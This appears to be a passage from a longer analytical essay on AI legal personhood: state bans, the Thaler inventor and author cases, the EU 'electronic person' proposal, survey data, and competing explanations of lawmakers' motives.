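AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve states since 2022, four of which became law. The table shows where the main bills stand.

| State | What it excludes | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI, animals, nature, objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | AI, through a definition of "person" | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | AI, animals, nature, objects | Law since 2024 |
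| Tennessee | AI, software, machines | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | AI | Passed the House; not enacted |
| Ohio | AI | In a House committee |
| Missouri | AI in one bill; Utah's list in another | Not enacted |
| Washington and South Carolina | Utah's list | Not enacted |
| Wisconsin | AI | Not enacted |

North Dakota's law may not belong in this group. As introduced, the bill would have denied personhood to AI, animals and nature, but also to corporations and government bodies. It was the only proposal to treat companies like everything else that is not human. Legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) called the law a ban on AI personhood, while Liebman does not count it as one.

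Legislators' reasons have changed. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a 2026 report by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander, traces the bills of 2022 to 2024 mainly to opposition to rights for rivers and other parts of nature. Since 2025 most bills have been about AI itself, and their sponsors talk about religion, liability and child safety. Washington's bill is an exception. Its sponsor introduced it three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River.

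The best-known bill, Ohio's House Bill 469, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). They could not marry, own property, lead a business or bear liability. The bill would require developers and owners to prioritise safety, and would hold users liable. It is in committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, and will lapse when the two-year session ends this month unless both chambers pass it.

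Its sponsor, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, has given a practical reason and a religious one. According to AI Humanist's *What is a person?*, he wants to stop people from using "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence. He also cites the Christian doctrine that only humans bear the image of God. Claggett told reporters that if a donkey could speak, "that does not make the donkey a human", and that AI would "forever and always be non-sentient". A good insurance scheme for AI agents could change the liability argument but not the religious one.

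Of the 2026 bills on AI personhood, only Tennessee's has passed. The House approved it 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6. According to FastDemocracy, "person" in the state's code no longer includes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. The law does not mention animals. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates in Wyoming and abroad who had tried to run AI systems for public office.

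In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. His bill passed the House by 94 votes to 2 in March but did not become law. By June he was talking about bringing back some of his AI proposals in new versions, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). One of Missouri's bills, the House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, defines a person as a natural person or anything else state law recognises as one, except an AI system. This definition protects the legal personhood of every company in the state and gives no reason for excluding AI.

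The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of these laws expires or provides for a review of the science. It suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies found that scientific understanding had changed. Its claim that the laws close the question "permanently" is too strong, because a later legislature can repeal them by an ordinary vote. Unless one does, judges in these states can't respond to new evidence, as the legislatures intended.

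The laws change little in practice, since AI systems had no rights to lose. They also leave a large gap because, as AI Frontiers notes, they do not address whether a nonperson can run a corporation. An AI system that could not own a bank account in Utah might still control a company that owns one.

### Inventors and authors

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has asked patent and copyright offices around the world to name his AI systems as inventors and authors. He applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light that he said a system called DABUS had devised alone.

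In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patent cases held that an inventor must be a human being. Judge Leonard Stark relied on the Patent Act, which describes an inventor as an "individual", a word the Supreme Court had earlier read as normally meaning a human. Stark wrote that the court therefore did not need to consider the nature of invention or the rights, if any, of AI systems. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2023.

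The United Kingdom Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023, in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents*. Lord Kitchin wrote that DABUS was "not a person, let alone a natural person". Nobody had argued that DABUS was a person, so the court did not have to decide the question. The court also rejected Thaler's claim that he was entitled to the inventions because he owned the machine. It left open whether Parliament should allow patents on inventions made by AI. An Australian judge had accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeals court reversed that decision the next year.

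The copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerned a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Thaler named his "Creativity Machine" as its only author and himself as the owner of the copyright. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that copyright protects only works created by human beings. The Copyright Act does not define "author", but Judge Patricia Millett pointed to provisions that make sense only for people. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, for example, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, which ended it.

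Thaler wanted the copyright for himself, so the dispute was narrower than Liebman's summary of the ruling, which is that AI cannot own the copyright in what it creates. No one in these cases asked a court to give a machine a right of its own. A legislature could also give Thaler the copyright without making any machine a person. Britain's 1988 copyright statute took this approach to computer-generated works by treating whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author.

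Under the Copyright Act, Naruto the macaque could not sue and the Creativity Machine could not be an author. A corporation can be an author, because the Act treats an employer as the author of what its employees create at work. Millett reasoned that a corporation gets the copyright only because a human made the work, an answer much like DiFiore's.

### The electronic person

The European Parliament made the most serious official proposal to recognise AI systems. In February 2017 it voted by 396 to 123 for a resolution on robotics, which asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, a new legal status for robots in the long run, under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The resolution also discussed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The proposed status was meant to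 help accident victims, and the resolution did not suggest that robots could suffer or that they deserved liberty.

More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do, and feared that manufacturers would escape responsibility. The Commission left it out of its AI strategy that April. By October 2020 Parliament had changed its mind, and recommended in a further resolution that any new liability rules start from the position that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on the companies that supply and use AI. New product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

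The Law Commission of England and Wales, an official body that reviews the law, raised the question again in its July 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law*. It described legal personality for AI as a potentially radical option that might fill gaps in liability but could also shield developers from claims. It made no recommendation and doubted that current systems were advanced enough to justify the change.

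### What people say in surveys

Legislators' votes don't always reflect public opinion. During debate on Utah's bill, a student told the committee that 60% of residents in a state survey supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake. The bill still passed easily, with most Republicans voting for it and most Democrats against.

*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, reports a survey of 1,061 American adults about nine groups, including corporations, animals, future generations and AI that can feel pleasure and pain. About a third of respondents would grant personhood to sentient AI in at least some cases, the lowest share for any group. More would grant it to corporations, yet respondents thought corporations should have the least legal protection of the nine groups and sentient AI the second least.

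Respondents were asked to assume that the AI could feel, so doubts about machine consciousness should not explain the result, although some people may have found this hard to take seriously. Martínez and Winter conclude that ordinary people's ideas about legal status, like the law itself, do not rest only on the capacity for pleasure and pain.

Later surveys found a little more sympathy. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, surveyed 3,500 people in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69% wanted a ban on building it. One in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient.

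Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. In both groups, more people supported welfare protections for such systems than opposed them, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32% of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, while 62% preferred some protection that still allowed people to use them.

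Legal academics seem more open to animals' claims than judges have been. Martínez and Winter also surveyed 516 law professors in English-speaking countries and report that the professors generally saw a plausible legal basis for giving animals standing in at least some cases, which falls short of support for personhood.

### Which explanation fits

The sentience explanation fits these measures poorly. Idaho and Utah excluded animals from personhood in the same sentence as AI, though there is little dispute that animals can suffer. The bills in Ohio and Missouri treat sentience as relevant, since their sponsors would otherwise have had no reason to deny that AI has it. But the bills declare that AI is not sentient, whereas Britain's Animal Welfare Act requires ministers to look at the evidence before they extend it to another species.

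Accountability explains the European proposal of 2017 but not its rejection or the American bans. None of the bans makes an exception for an AI system with money or insurance. Ohio's bill would forbid AI systems to bear liability at all, so even a system fully able to answer for its actions would still not qualify for personhood.

The species explanation fits much better. It predicts that evidence about a machine's abilities will not matter, and Claggett says it will not. It also explains why legislators put elephants and software on the same list. But it concerns basic rights such as liberty, and does not explain why Utah expressly refused AI the more limited status of a company.

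The human-interest explanation accounts for that refusal. Legislators in Ohio and the European experts both worried that companies would use AI persons to avoid paying for harm, and the same concern for people explains why every ban that passed left corporations alone. This explanation fits slightly more of the record than the species explanation does. It still has its old weakness, however, because the Commission would also have served human interests if it had created electronic persons to compensate accident victims.

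The record is also more limited than the number of bills suggests. Washington and South Carolina copied Utah's list word for word, as did one of Missouri's bills, so the four are closer to one decision than to four. Legislators gave up nothing by refusing something that almost nobody had asked for. No court has yet had to rule on a petition to free an AI system, and nobody has shown a legislature strong evidence that AI systems can suffer.

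Future cases could help distinguish between the explanations. If a state let an insured AI agent trade in its own name, that would support the accountability and human-interest explanations and count against a strict reading of the bans. If scientists agreed that an AI system suffered and courts still refused to give it any protection from its owner, the sentience explanation would fail for AI, as it has for elephants. Ehrett opposes AI personhood but expects politicians to recognise some form of it eventually. He thinks its supporters could build a respectable argument on the rights of corporations.
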